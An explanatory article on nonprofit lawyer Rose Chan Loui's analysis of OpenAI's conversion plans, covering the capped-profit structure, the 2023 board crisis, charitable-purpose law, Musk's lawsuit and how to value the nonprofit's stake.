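# Rose Chan Loui's analysis of OpenAI's nonprofit-to-for-profit conversion

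## Rose Chan Loui and the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity created a business under its control to raise money from investors, and in 2024 OpenAI's leaders set out to end that control. Rose Chan Loui, a lawyer who specialises in nonprofits and tax, has analysed OpenAI's structure since shortly after November 2023, when the charity's board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive. She starts by asking what the charity is still obliged to do under its founding purpose, and what it should receive for anything it gives up.

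After law school at New York University, Chan Loui worked on litigation and tax at the firm Latham & Watkins, handled tax disputes at the oil company ARCO, co-founded Deloitte's tax disputes group, and later advised nonprofits at Rodriguez Horii Choi & Cafferata, according to UCLA Law's *Rose Chan Loui*. She is the founding executive director of UCLA Law's center on philanthropy and nonprofits, which opened about a month before the crisis. She wrote the early work on OpenAI with two colleagues there. Jill Horwitz, the center's founding faculty director, is an expert on nonprofit health care, where many hospitals and insurers turned from charities into businesses during the 1990s. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, teaches nonprofit law with Chan Loui, according to the American Law Institute's *Rose Cecile Chan Loui*.

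### How a charity came to control a business

An American charity has no owners. Its founding document states a charitable purpose, and the law limits the use of its assets to that purpose. Its directors owe it a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. The state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities on the public's behalf.

OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, is a charity of this kind. It incorporated in Delaware to fund AI research for the public's benefit, and registered in California, where it operates. Chan Loui (2024) recounts in *OpenAI's structure raises questions about protecting its charitable mission* that by 2019 it had raised only $130 million of the $1 billion it needed. Its board concluded that donations would never pay for the research. But a charity cannot sell shares, so investors needed something else to invest in.

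The board chose a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, the limited partners put in money and share the profits, while a general partner makes the decisions. The nonprofit, employees and early investors owned OpenAI LP together. The general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, a separate company that the nonprofit owned and controlled and that tax law treated as part of the nonprofit. The nonprofit could therefore keep all of the authority no matter how much of the money came from others.

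Microsoft invested in the operating company, OpenAI LLC, which sat below the partnership. OpenAI GP LLC, the general partner, managed that company too, so the nonprofit's board controlled both businesses through it. The operating agreement included a warning that investors should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

It is less clear what Microsoft held in return. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) described Microsoft as a minority owner. In a November 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Chan Loui said that OpenAI's website had used the same term until December 2023, when OpenAI corrected it to say that Microsoft had only a profits interest, meaning a right to share in profits. She and her colleagues suspected that questions from competition authorities had prompted the change. In her own column, she put the interest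 at 40 per cent, while TechCentral had reported that Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the company. She also thought that newer investors had invested through further subsidiaries, which outsiders could not examine.

It is not unusual for a charity to own a business. In the interview, Chan Loui gives the example of a spaghetti factory. The factory pays tax because it is unrelated to the charity's purpose, and the remaining profit goes to the charity for charitable use. OpenAI differed in how much outside money was invested below the nonprofit parent. The nonprofit reported assets of $19 million for 2022. By early 2024, the press was reporting that the company was worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

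### Five protections

OpenAI's founders foresaw that investors might pull the company away from its purpose. Chan Loui lists five features that they built in against this:

1. The nonprofit controlled the company through the general partner.
2. The nonprofit's directors had to serve its mission, which OpenAI described as developing safe and broadly beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work).
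3. A majority of the directors had to be independent, which for OpenAI meant that they held no equity in the company.
4. A profit cap limited the returns of investors and employees, and all profit above it was to go to the nonprofit.
5. Investors' rights stopped at AGI. Once the company reached it, Microsoft would have no claim on the new technology, and the nonprofit's board would decide when that moment had come.

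She doubted that these would hold, and the profit cap shows why. It was set at 100 times the investment for Microsoft and the earliest investors, so a person who put in $10 million could take out $1 billion. Microsoft had put in more than $10 billion, so its share of the profits could pass $1 trillion before reaching the cap. For comparison, Chan Loui pointed out that the chipmaker Nvidia's stock had risen about thirtyfold in five years. Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui (2024), in *Legal Complications Await If OpenAI Tries To Shake Off Control*, counted only ten companies that had made over 100 times the money invested in them in the past decade. Nor did Chan Loui know of any limit on how much more investment OpenAI could accept, and every new dollar on such terms further delayed the nonprofit's share. She also raised evidence on the other side. Investors in 2024 wanted the cap removed, which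 suggests they thought profits could reach it.

The AGI clause had a different weakness, which was that it depended on the board's judgement. OpenAI defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", but experts do not agree on any definition. Microsoft would lose its rights once the board declared AGI, so it had an incentive to delay the declaration, while the nonprofit stood to gain from it. The decision therefore required directors with technical judgement who were willing to use it against the company's largest investor. Chan Loui observed that by August 2024 the academic and policy specialists who arguably had this expertise had left the board.

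A charity's purpose binds its directors more tightly than the public aims of a Delaware public benefit corporation do. OpenAI planned in 2024 to turn the company into a corporation of this kind, a for-profit whose directors balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), an interview for the podcast Capitalisn't, Chan Loui said that the form gives a company permission to consider the public good. When a host asked what such an aspiration amounts to, she replied, "It's good PR." That is somewhat too dismissive, since the directors do have a duty to weigh the public benefit, and OpenAI describes the form as one that "has to consider" both shareholders and the mission. But her underlying contrast with a charity, where the purpose comes first, still holds.

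### The crisis of November 2023

In June 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that this was important. The nonprofit's board removed him on 17 November 2023 (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). It offered little explanation. The directors said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered their work (quoted by the law firm Foley & Lardner, 2024). Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recruited Altman. Five days after the firing, Altman was back at OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and a new board was forming under Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce.

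Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz responded with "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI", published in Tax Notes Federal on 8 January 2024. A shorter version, "The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI", appeared on a Columbia Law School blog in March. They argued that press coverage had focused on the wrong party. Every OpenAI entity existed to advance a charity's purpose, and the elaborate structure was worth nothing unless the charity's directors did their duty to the charity. Most of the directors who voted against Altman had no financial interest in the company. They seemed worried that they were losing the ability to supervise him and therefore could not tell whether he was advancing the nonprofit's purpose. Chan Loui and her coauthors concluded that the directors had acted responsibly if that was their reason.

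The legal standard makes this easier to defend than it may sound. Aprill and Horwitz (2025) explain in *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits* that a charity's director must act in good faith and in a way that he or she reasonably believes to serve the charity "in light of its purposes". So the directors could have met their duty of loyalty even if they misjudged Altman. The duty of care, which Aprill and Horwitz describe as a duty to oversee the charity, may also require more of directors in a complex organisation than in a simple one, and OpenAI was among the most complex charities.

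In early 2024 the article's argument rested on a guess about motives. Witnesses revealed much more under oath in spring 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor. The testimony closest to the article's guess came from Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who removed Altman. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and of growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm as the stakes for AI safety were rising. Helen Toner, another of the directors, described a pattern of behaviour that included resistance to the board's oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and also a director, had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying",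 according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, was not on the board, but she also complained that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman denied the charge of a culture of lying and called himself honest and trustworthy, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The new board had earlier hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. By OpenAI's account of the findings in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or finances, and Altman's conduct did not require removal. These findings weaken the view that the directors were stopping a dangerous product. They do much less damage to the article's claim, which was only that the board feared losing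 its ability to supervise. Directors without their own staff depend on management for information, and once they stop believing what management tells them, they cannot do the job the law gives them. On the evidence now available, the article looks right about the directors' reasons. There is much less evidence that they chose a sensible moment or explained themselves well enough to be believed.

### Why the employees' support counted for less

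Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz discounted the staff's near-unanimous support for Altman, which had seemed at the time to be a judgment against the board. They wrote that the protest letter "may have meant more" if its signatories had not had an interest in cashing in on the company's valuation. Chan Loui made the same point to 80,000 Hours, saying that the nonprofit's original employees had moved into the for-profit business and now held interests in it, which left few people "standing up for that nonprofit".

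A financial stake is a reason to trust someone's testimony less, but it does not prove the testimony false. Employees may also have thought the firing unfair, or feared for work they believed in. Chan Loui said on Capitalisn't that when OpenAI was starting, co-founder Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten AI researchers at well below what Google or Microsoft would pay, and nine accepted because they cared how AI would develop. Financial interest also does not easily explain Sutskever, who voted to remove Altman despite holding a stake in the company, then reversed himself. Arise News reported that his stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025. It is safer to argue from OpenAI's structure, which gave almost everyone who worked there a reason to prefer the company's value to the nonprofit's authority, while a board that wanted to use that authority needed those same people to stay.

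### "A heroic task"

The three authors expected the situation to get worse. A reconstituted board might dissolve the charity or rewrite its purpose to suit the business. Either step would require notice to regulators, and the existing assets would have to remain charitable, but state and federal regulators had depleted budgets. The authors wrote that protecting the charity would be "a heroic task in the face of the overwhelming profit-making incentives".

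They also worried about subtler influence. Microsoft got a nonvoting observer seat on the new board, and Aprill and Horwitz later cited the 2024 article for the point that a nonvoting member can distort a board's decisions. Altman has come close to conceding the larger argument. In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, he said the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that a governance failure of its own kind, California Insider reported. Chan Loui and her coauthors were too pessimistic on one point, since by November 2024 the attorneys general of Delaware and California were both reviewing OpenAI's plans, which Chan Loui called encouraging.

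The main events since the article are these:

- 2024: OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control and make the company a public benefit corporation.
- February 2025: Musk led an unsolicited bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets.
- March 2025: a federal judge declined to halt the restructuring while Musk's lawsuit went on.
- May 2025: OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control.
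- October 2025: a recapitalization replaced the capped profit interests with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, as UCLA Law's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* records.
- May 2026: the judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

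## Whether OpenAI could change its charitable purpose, and who could object

Elon Musk lost his case in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI could lawfully change its nonprofit's charitable purpose. Chan Loui had pressed that question well before the trial. Her answer starts from a few lines in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, the Delaware document that created it.

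### Two versions of the purpose

Under the 2015 certificate, the nonprofit's specific purpose was to pay for the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. The nonprofit promised that the technology would benefit the public and that, "when applicable", the nonprofit would seek to make it open source, meaning free for anyone to use and change. In November 2024, Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that this purpose still bound the board.

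By February 2025, Chan Loui was quoting a different statement of the nonprofit's purpose, which was now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. The nonprofit could also support safe development through education and policy research. A looser promise to distribute the technology for the public's benefit had replaced the open-source promise.

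The date of the change is uncertain. Chan Loui said on 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* in February 2025 that OpenAI probably made it when the big investors came in, which would mean 2019 or later, but she called this a pure guess. A federal judge was still quoting the older text in March 2025.

The two versions of the purpose favour different sides. If the nonprofit exists to pay for AI development, a shortage of capital is a serious obstacle to its purpose. In November 2024, Chan Loui considered the directors' position and acknowledged that they could not develop AGI without more investment. In the later version, the purpose concerns what happens to humanity, and research is only one means of serving it. Her criticism grew sharper in 2025, when she was working from the later version and had seen OpenAI's proposal.

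Chan Loui also noticed that OpenAI had not included a catch-all phrase allowing any lawful charitable purpose. Many charities add one, which makes a later change of direction easier.

### What OpenAI proposed in December 2024

OpenAI published its plan in a blog post just after Christmas, saying that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the plan, the company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would lose control, receive a minority stake, and support charitable work in sectors such as health care, education and science.

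This surprised Chan Loui and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, who had both assumed in November that the nonprofit would at least keep working on AI. She guessed that OpenAI was copying the hospital conversions of the 1990s, which produced general grantmaking foundations. In a 2025 article for ProMarket, a publication connected with the University of Chicago, Chan Loui wrote that the plan would invert OpenAI's structure and make the nonprofit parent a typical corporate foundation. She accepted that the foundation could be one of the richest in the country and do a lot of good.

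OpenAI also faced deadlines for the conversion. Investors who had put in $6.6 billion in 2024 could ask for it back if the conversion took more than two years. In April 2025 OpenAI raised another $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, but it could lose $20 billion of the new funding if it did not restructure by the end of the year.

### The test for a new purpose

A charity has some freedom to use money it raises in future for new purposes, but much less freedom with what it already owns, because it acquired those assets by making a public promise. It generally needs a court's permission to redirect them, and the attorney general takes part in the case. Lawyers call this doctrine *cy pres*, from the Old French for "as near as possible".

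The court can approve a new purpose only if the existing one has become illegal, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The new purpose must be as close as possible to the original.

Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz applied this test in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). Working towards AGI that benefits humanity is neither illegal nor impossible. A purpose is wasteful when the charity has more assets than it needs, and OpenAI was complaining that it had too few. The only remaining ground was impracticability, which they called ill-defined and rarely applied.

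OpenAI had not publicly made a legal case on this ground, and Chan Loui wondered whether it had even noticed the hurdle, so she put together the best case she could. In this argument, OpenAI's leaders see themselves as the good guys in a race that includes bad actors, and they believe humanity will benefit if OpenAI wins. Winning takes enormous sums that investors will not provide while a charity is in charge, so the nonprofit's control gets in the way of the nonprofit's purpose.

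She replied that this conflates two goals. The certificate did not describe an AGI development company, and building AGI would not by itself have earned a tax exemption, since ordinary businesses are trying to build it too. She and Horwitz wrote that the purpose was "to protect humanity, not to win the race to achieving AGI". People who fear the technology argue that OpenAI could still pursue AGI more slowly and thoughtfully, and that this was why a nonprofit was in charge. OpenAI had also made two commitments that do not fit easily with a duty to finish first. It had said that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI, and it had promised to stop and help another developer that was doing better, although Wiblin recalled that this promise applied only under certain conditions.

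This reply is stronger against the later clause than against the 2015 one, which included developing AI technology in the stated purpose. But OpenAI's case also depended on the claim that investors would not invest while the nonprofit kept control. The October 2025 recapitalization weakened that claim, because it went ahead with the nonprofit still in control. Investors did get rid of the profit cap, which may always have mattered more to them. Even so, it is hard to call nonprofit control impracticable when OpenAI has kept it, at least formally.

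OpenAI could also defend the plan by denying that its purpose was changing. As Chan Loui understood its position, the nonprofit would still benefit humanity, but would now do so by spending its share of the company's profits on good causes. If a court accepted this, OpenAI would not need to pass the test. She thought the argument was plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for OpenAI's nonprofit, whose main activity was overseeing how the company developed AGI.

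Chan Loui overstated this a little in ProMarket when she wrote that the nonprofit's primary purpose was to control OpenAI's development work. Control is not mentioned in the passages she quotes from the certificate, and the nonprofit had no company to control in 2015. The word "ensure" is a safer basis for the argument. A foundation that pays for clinics and schools may do a great deal for humanity, but it does not ensure anything about AGI. For the same reason, the plan would probably have failed the second stage of the test even if OpenAI had passed the first. The only connection she found between the new purpose and the old was "that little science part".

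### Three conditions for letting go

Chan Loui and Horwitz did not insist that the nonprofit remain the parent company for ever. They wrote in Bloomberg Law that it could pursue roughly its present purpose from outside, on three conditions:

1. It must receive fair market value for what it holds. This includes compensation for losing control and a share in the value that OpenAI expects to create, as well as enough liquid assets to operate.
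2. It must have an independent board, with more than half of the directors free of any economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. OpenAI's own definition ignored interests in partners.
3. Its new work should include monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, the new OpenAI among them.

The third condition connects the proposal to the legal test, because a watchdog would still be working on whether AGI benefits people. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours in February that a watchdog might be the nearest approximation to a place inside the company but was "definitely not the same", and she called that place priceless in a way. A month later she was less sure that it was worth keeping in all circumstances. She asked whether a well-funded and truly independent nonprofit might do better from outside if the directors would not contradict management when they disagreed with it.

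### Who can enforce the purpose

Attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose, and two have authority over OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general has authority because the nonprofit is incorporated there, and can examine whether the board is following the stated purpose, meeting its fiduciary duties and using a fair process to value the nonprofit's assets. California's attorney general has authority because OpenAI operates and holds assets there. A charity with assets in California must register with the attorney general, who can check that it uses them for its stated purpose and in line with what it has told the public.

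Delaware usually leaves corporations alone, so Chan Loui was surprised when its attorney general filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit promising to protect the public's interest. She still wondered how firm Delaware and California would be. Their attorneys general might lack the staff or money for a long case, and California's might overrule the office's own charity lawyers to keep a large employer in the state.

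It is easy to overstate how much formal power the two attorneys general had. Wiblin described OpenAI as trying to persuade both to sign off in advance, and Chan Loui agreed, but California law does not always require approval. Section 5913 of the Corporations Code requires a charity to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of substantially all of its assets. Section 5813.5 requires written approval when a charity with assets turns itself into a business corporation, but under the December plan the nonprofit would have remained a charity. Chan Loui has described the California duty as one of notice, with no deadline for the attorney general's decision. In practice the gap between notice and approval is fairly small, because an attorney general who objects can sue, and few investors would want to put billions into a restructuring that a state was trying to undo.

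Chan Loui treated federal tax law as a minor issue. The nonprofit is exempt from income tax, but as far as she knew, OpenAI had made no profit to tax. If it did make money from commercial products such as ChatGPT, the for-profit subsidiary would owe tax on it anyway. She also found it odd that Musk relied on the tax deduction for his own gifts, because she thought only the Internal Revenue Service could contest that deduction. The government had therefore probably lost little revenue. Separate federal rules against running a charity for private benefit still applied, however, and she remarked in November 2024 that there seemed to be "an awful lot of private benefit going on".

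### Musk and the problem of standing

Attorneys general can also decide to do nothing, in which case a challenge can proceed only if someone else has standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Musk's lawsuit became the test of this. He sued in a California state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August. He had given OpenAI more than $44 million, and he alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman had obtained it by promising to put people before profit. By November the complaint ran to 26 claims, some on behalf of xAI, his own AI company.

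Donors normally can't sue a charity over how it uses their gifts. Chan Loui explained in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* of March 2025 that California allows suits over misused charitable assets by the charity itself, its members, officers and directors, the attorney general, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, such as a right to get them back. Musk was no longer a director, so he needed something like a contract, but he had only emails and no grant agreement.

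In September 2017 Musk wrote in an email that he would stop funding OpenAI until it firmly committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered these emails in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She called them highly suggestive, but OpenAI also had evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit himself. She refused to halt the restructuring before trial because she thought Musk's chance of success was a "toss-up", which is not enough for an injunction.

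The rest of the judge's reasoning was much less favorable to OpenAI. She wrote that if a charitable trust existed, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. She also saw "significant and irreparable harm" in using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a business. She offered to try this claim in autumn 2025, years before the full case could be ready. Chan Loui was encouraged, and thought it plausible that the judge was signalling to the attorneys general that they should step in.

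Chan Loui and Wiblin took the toss-up to be about standing, which is not quite right. The judge was unsure whether the emails had created a contract or a trust. In a footnote she accepted Musk's standing for the purposes of the motion, treating him as a settlor, the person who sets up a trust. (On a separate claim of self-dealing, she held that he had no standing.)

Chan Loui pointed out that OpenAI is a nonprofit corporation whose assets are charitable because of the commitments it made to the public, starting with its certificate of incorporation. They would be charitable even if Musk had never donated. So if a court found that his emails created no contract, the nonprofit's obligation to the public would be just as strong, but Musk would be the wrong person to enforce it.

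Chan Loui described two ways someone else could bring a challenge. One is relator status, which an attorney general can grant to let a private party sue on the state's behalf under the attorney general's supervision. Musk had asked California for this status but had received no answer by March 2025. He had listed the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant because Bonta had not responded to Musk's efforts to bring him in as a plaintiff. In April Bonta declined to join the case. Chan Loui said that California rarely grants relator status, and that the grants she had seen were mostly in disputes over public office.

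A court can also admit a party with a special interest in the charity's work, such as a foundation concerned with AI safety. Chan Loui gave four factors:

- The attorney general is not acting, for example for lack of money or staff.
- The charitable assets would otherwise go unprotected.
- The alleged misconduct is serious.
- The remedy is a suitable way to enforce the charity's purposes.

Her example came from Hawaii, where a court let neighbours sue to keep a food concession off land held in trust, even though the attorney general was on the other side. She thought OpenAI's case could meet the test. But the first factor would have been hard to satisfy, because both attorneys general had said publicly that they were reviewing the plan, and a judge would have had to decide that they were not doing enough before they had finished.

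### The verdict

The trial in Musk's suit against OpenAI began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had come without conditions and that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the nine jurors reached their verdict in two hours. They found that Musk had missed the three-year limit for his claims.

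Before trial, Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case on this ground because Musk's version of events put his claims within the limit, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. After the verdict, she adopted the jury's finding and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The claims against Microsoft failed for the same reason.

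The jurors answered only questions about timing, but both sides drew broader conclusions from the verdict. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that only the date was in doubt. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Winning that appeal on timing would not by itself settle whether OpenAI had broken its charitable obligations.

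### What Chan Loui expected

When Wiblin asked in February 2025 how likely the conversion was to fail, Chan Loui did not give a number. She expected a delay while the attorneys general read the documents, and then some kind of deal, though she might not be happy with it. Speaking as a former practitioner, she had said in November that the best result would be an agreement the attorney general could support. In March she said she could "definitely see a path" in which the attorneys general negotiated conditions.

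The attorneys general got OpenAI to agree to terms, and the recapitalization met the investors' year-end deadline. Because the nonprofit kept control, OpenAI never had to show a court that its charitable purpose had become impracticable.

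## What the nonprofit owned and what it should be paid

Under OpenAI's plan of December 2024, the nonprofit would have given up control of the company in exchange for shares. A charity may sell what it owns, but it must use the proceeds for charitable purposes, so selling for too little would hand charitable money to investors and employees. The usual standard is fair market value, the price that informed, unpressured and independent parties would agree on.

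In November 2024, Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit seemed to own intellectual property, a right to profits above the cap, and control of the company. The figures then circulating for its compensation ranged from about $37 billion to about $80 billion. She had heard the lower figure described as payment for the intellectual property, while the higher one was half of the company's $157 billion valuation. She doubted that the nonprofit was due as much as half, because others had stakes too. She said she was not a valuation expert and that investment bankers would have to work out the amount.

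### Intellectual property

The nonprofit did OpenAI's early research. In April 2025, on Chicago Booth Review's podcast, Chan Loui said the nonprofit's most aggressive argument would be that everything the company later produced came from it, because it had supplied about $140 million, the employees and the original technology. But investors had paid for much of the later work and had a right to be paid first. She admitted she found it hard to say where the charitable assets ended.

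Luigi Zingales, one of the hosts, proposed giving the charity all the value that existed before a new investment and at least a fraction of the value the investment added. This would work for a charity taking its first outside investment, but by 2025 Microsoft alone had already invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and received rights in return.

OpenAI had put a dollar value on the early technology. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports testimony from the trial of Musk's lawsuit by David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Musk. A 2023 agreement credited the nonprofit with a $60.8 million investment for its intellectual property and entitled it to $6.08 billion in return. Investors and the nonprofit together were due $275 billion, of which the nonprofit would receive a little over 2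 per cent and Microsoft about a third. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was 15 times more important than the nonprofit's.

His comparison makes the nonprofit's terms look worse than they were. The nonprofit was due 100 times the $60.8 million that the agreement credited it with, plus any profits left after the $275 billion, while Microsoft was due only about seven times its money. The more important question is whether $60.8 million was a fair price for the research that started the company. It looks low beside the $37 billion that people were discussing a year later.

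### Profits above the cap

The value of those remaining profits depends heavily on the cap. Chan Loui reached her figure of $1 trillion by applying a cap of 100 times to $10 billion of Microsoft's money. With a cap of ten times, the company would have to pay out only $100 billion on the same investment before the nonprofit received anything.

The trial showed that Microsoft's cap was much lower. In a January 2023 memo to the board, Microsoft president Brad Smith gave a target of $92 billion on a total investment of about $13 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'*. The threshold for everyone covered by the 2023 agreement was $275 billion, roughly a quarter of what Chan Loui had feared.

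But the threshold was due to rise, because from 2025 investors' targets increased by 20 per cent a year until they were paid. At that rate, Microsoft's $92 billion would double in under four years. Schizer pointed out that these increases reduced the profits left for the nonprofit. Delay would therefore have cost the nonprofit money, and Wiblin expected OpenAI to reinvest its earnings for a very long time. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted the cap as early as 2019, writing to colleagues that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire.

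A right to distant profits can still be valuable. Wiblin compared two cases. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion and owed investors more than that, the nonprofit's right would be worth nothing. If OpenAI had a 99 per cent chance of making nothing and a 1 per cent chance of making $100 trillion, the right would be worth about $1 trillion on average. Uncertainty makes the right more valuable because the nonprofit loses nothing more when the company does badly and collects nearly everything when it does extremely well.

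The argument is sound, but it cannot be used to set a price, because nobody can tell a 1 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance, and the price would differ tenfold between them. The investors' wish to remove the cap is better evidence that the nonprofit's right to profits above it had value. The trial figures strengthen this evidence, because a company already valued at $157 billion could reach a threshold of $275 billion.

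They also help explain a disagreement between bankers during the 2025 negotiations. GeekWire reports that Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft's claim was a fixed sum, so it made up a larger share of a less valuable company. At $177 billion, investors' claims exceeded the company's value, so the value of the nonprofit's right to the remainder depended entirely on growth. At $353 billion, the company was already worth more than those claims.

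The October 2025 recapitalization valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Increasing the $275 billion by 20 per cent for one year gives $330 billion, which leaves $170 billion for the nonprofit, less whatever OpenAI owed to people who invested after 2023. The Edge Singapore reported that the nonprofit received shares worth roughly $130 billion. This is a crude check, since the $500 billion valuation was based on the caps being removed, but it suggests that the payment for the profit interest was at least in a reasonable range.

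### The control premium

Buyers usually pay extra for a stake that lets them run the business. Wiblin put this control premium at 20 to 40 per cent, and Chan Loui had also heard 40 per cent. On a stake worth $40 billion, it would add $8 billion to $16 billion, for a total of $48 billion to $56 billion.

That may be the wrong base, because the nonprofit controlled the whole company, including the parts whose profits belonged to others. If the premium applied to the full $157 billion, it would be $31 billion to $63 billion. Chan Loui raised this difficulty without resolving it. She was encouraged that, as she understood it, the nonprofit's lawyers agreed that some premium was due.

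Wiblin suggested imagining an auction in which Microsoft, Google and national governments could all bid for control. Chan Loui found this interesting but doubted that Microsoft would allow such a sale. She was right to doubt it, because Microsoft had supplied 85 per cent of the limited partners' money and could therefore block a merger or a change of structure under the 2019 partnership agreement, according to GeekWire. Bidders would pay less for control that was subject to Microsoft's veto.

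She also wondered whether anyone would hold a controlling stake after the nonprofit left. If ownership was widely spread, no single buyer would gain control, so it was unclear who should pay for it. But investors as a group would still benefit, because no charity could overrule the company they owned. One way to price this benefit is to compare the company's value with and without the nonprofit in charge. Wiblin thought the nonprofit was owed a share based on the higher value, and OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the difference was small, since it was saying that investors would not pay for the company as it stood.

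### Whether money could replace control

These sums measure what control is worth to a buyer, but it may be worth much more to a charity whose purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Wiblin argued that even hundreds of billions of dollars in grants might not buy as much influence as a direct say in OpenAI's decisions. Foundations concerned with AI had struggled to spend more than a few billion dollars well, and much of the important work happens inside companies and governments. Chan Loui agreed, and said the nonprofit mattered because "they're in the middle of a corporation that is doing this work".

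Legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees went further in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general that opposed handing control of AGI's development to a for-profit company.

The position's value depends on directors using it, which makes it hard to call priceless. Satya Nadella of Microsoft testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to The Next Web. Wiblin himself put the chance that the board would hire staff and direct OpenAI's major decisions at perhaps 20 per cent. Money had also become more useful, because some safety research now needed tens or hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Chan Loui pointed out that an independent nonprofit with cash could support a different developer it thought safer, such as the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving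 OpenAI.

She also accepted that control might be worth little if it drove investors away, because the company could then run out of money or, in her words, be "beat to the finish line". Wiblin asked whether another investor, such as the Japanese group SoftBank, might accept the existing terms. SoftBank later led a financing that depended on the recapitalization closing by the end of 2025. This supports OpenAI's claim that the old structure was an obstacle, although the financing went ahead with the nonprofit still in control.

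"Priceless" is therefore best read as "very hard to replace". Chan Loui did not expect a court to forbid the deal on that basis. She thought that if someone sued successfully, the court would redo the valuation and order a larger payment. By April 2025 she preferred a different deal, in which the nonprofit would take less money and keep enough votes to stop unsafe development. This follows from her own argument, since a charity should sell control last if control is worth more to it than to anyone else.

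### Why shares alone would not do

OpenAI's December blog post mentioned only stock as payment. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and it may take years for the company to go public. A nonprofit paid in such shares could be very rich on paper and still be unable to make grants.

Wiblin thought this was close to negligent for a charity concerned with AGI. He argued that by the time OpenAI was a mature public company, AGI might already exist and the chance to shape it would have passed. Chan Loui compared it to being promised a bequest and "sitting around waiting for the other person to die".

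Chan Loui wanted the nonprofit to receive a mixture of cash and shares. Cash would pay for work straight away, and shares would let the nonprofit benefit if the company became immensely valuable. She also wanted some of the shares to carry votes. But OpenAI was short of cash despite its huge valuation and kept having to raise more, so she suggested that the company could promise the nonprofit a cash payment every year. Wiblin suggested giving the nonprofit a right to sell a tenth of its shares each year, which on a $40 billion stake would bring in about $4 billion in the first year.

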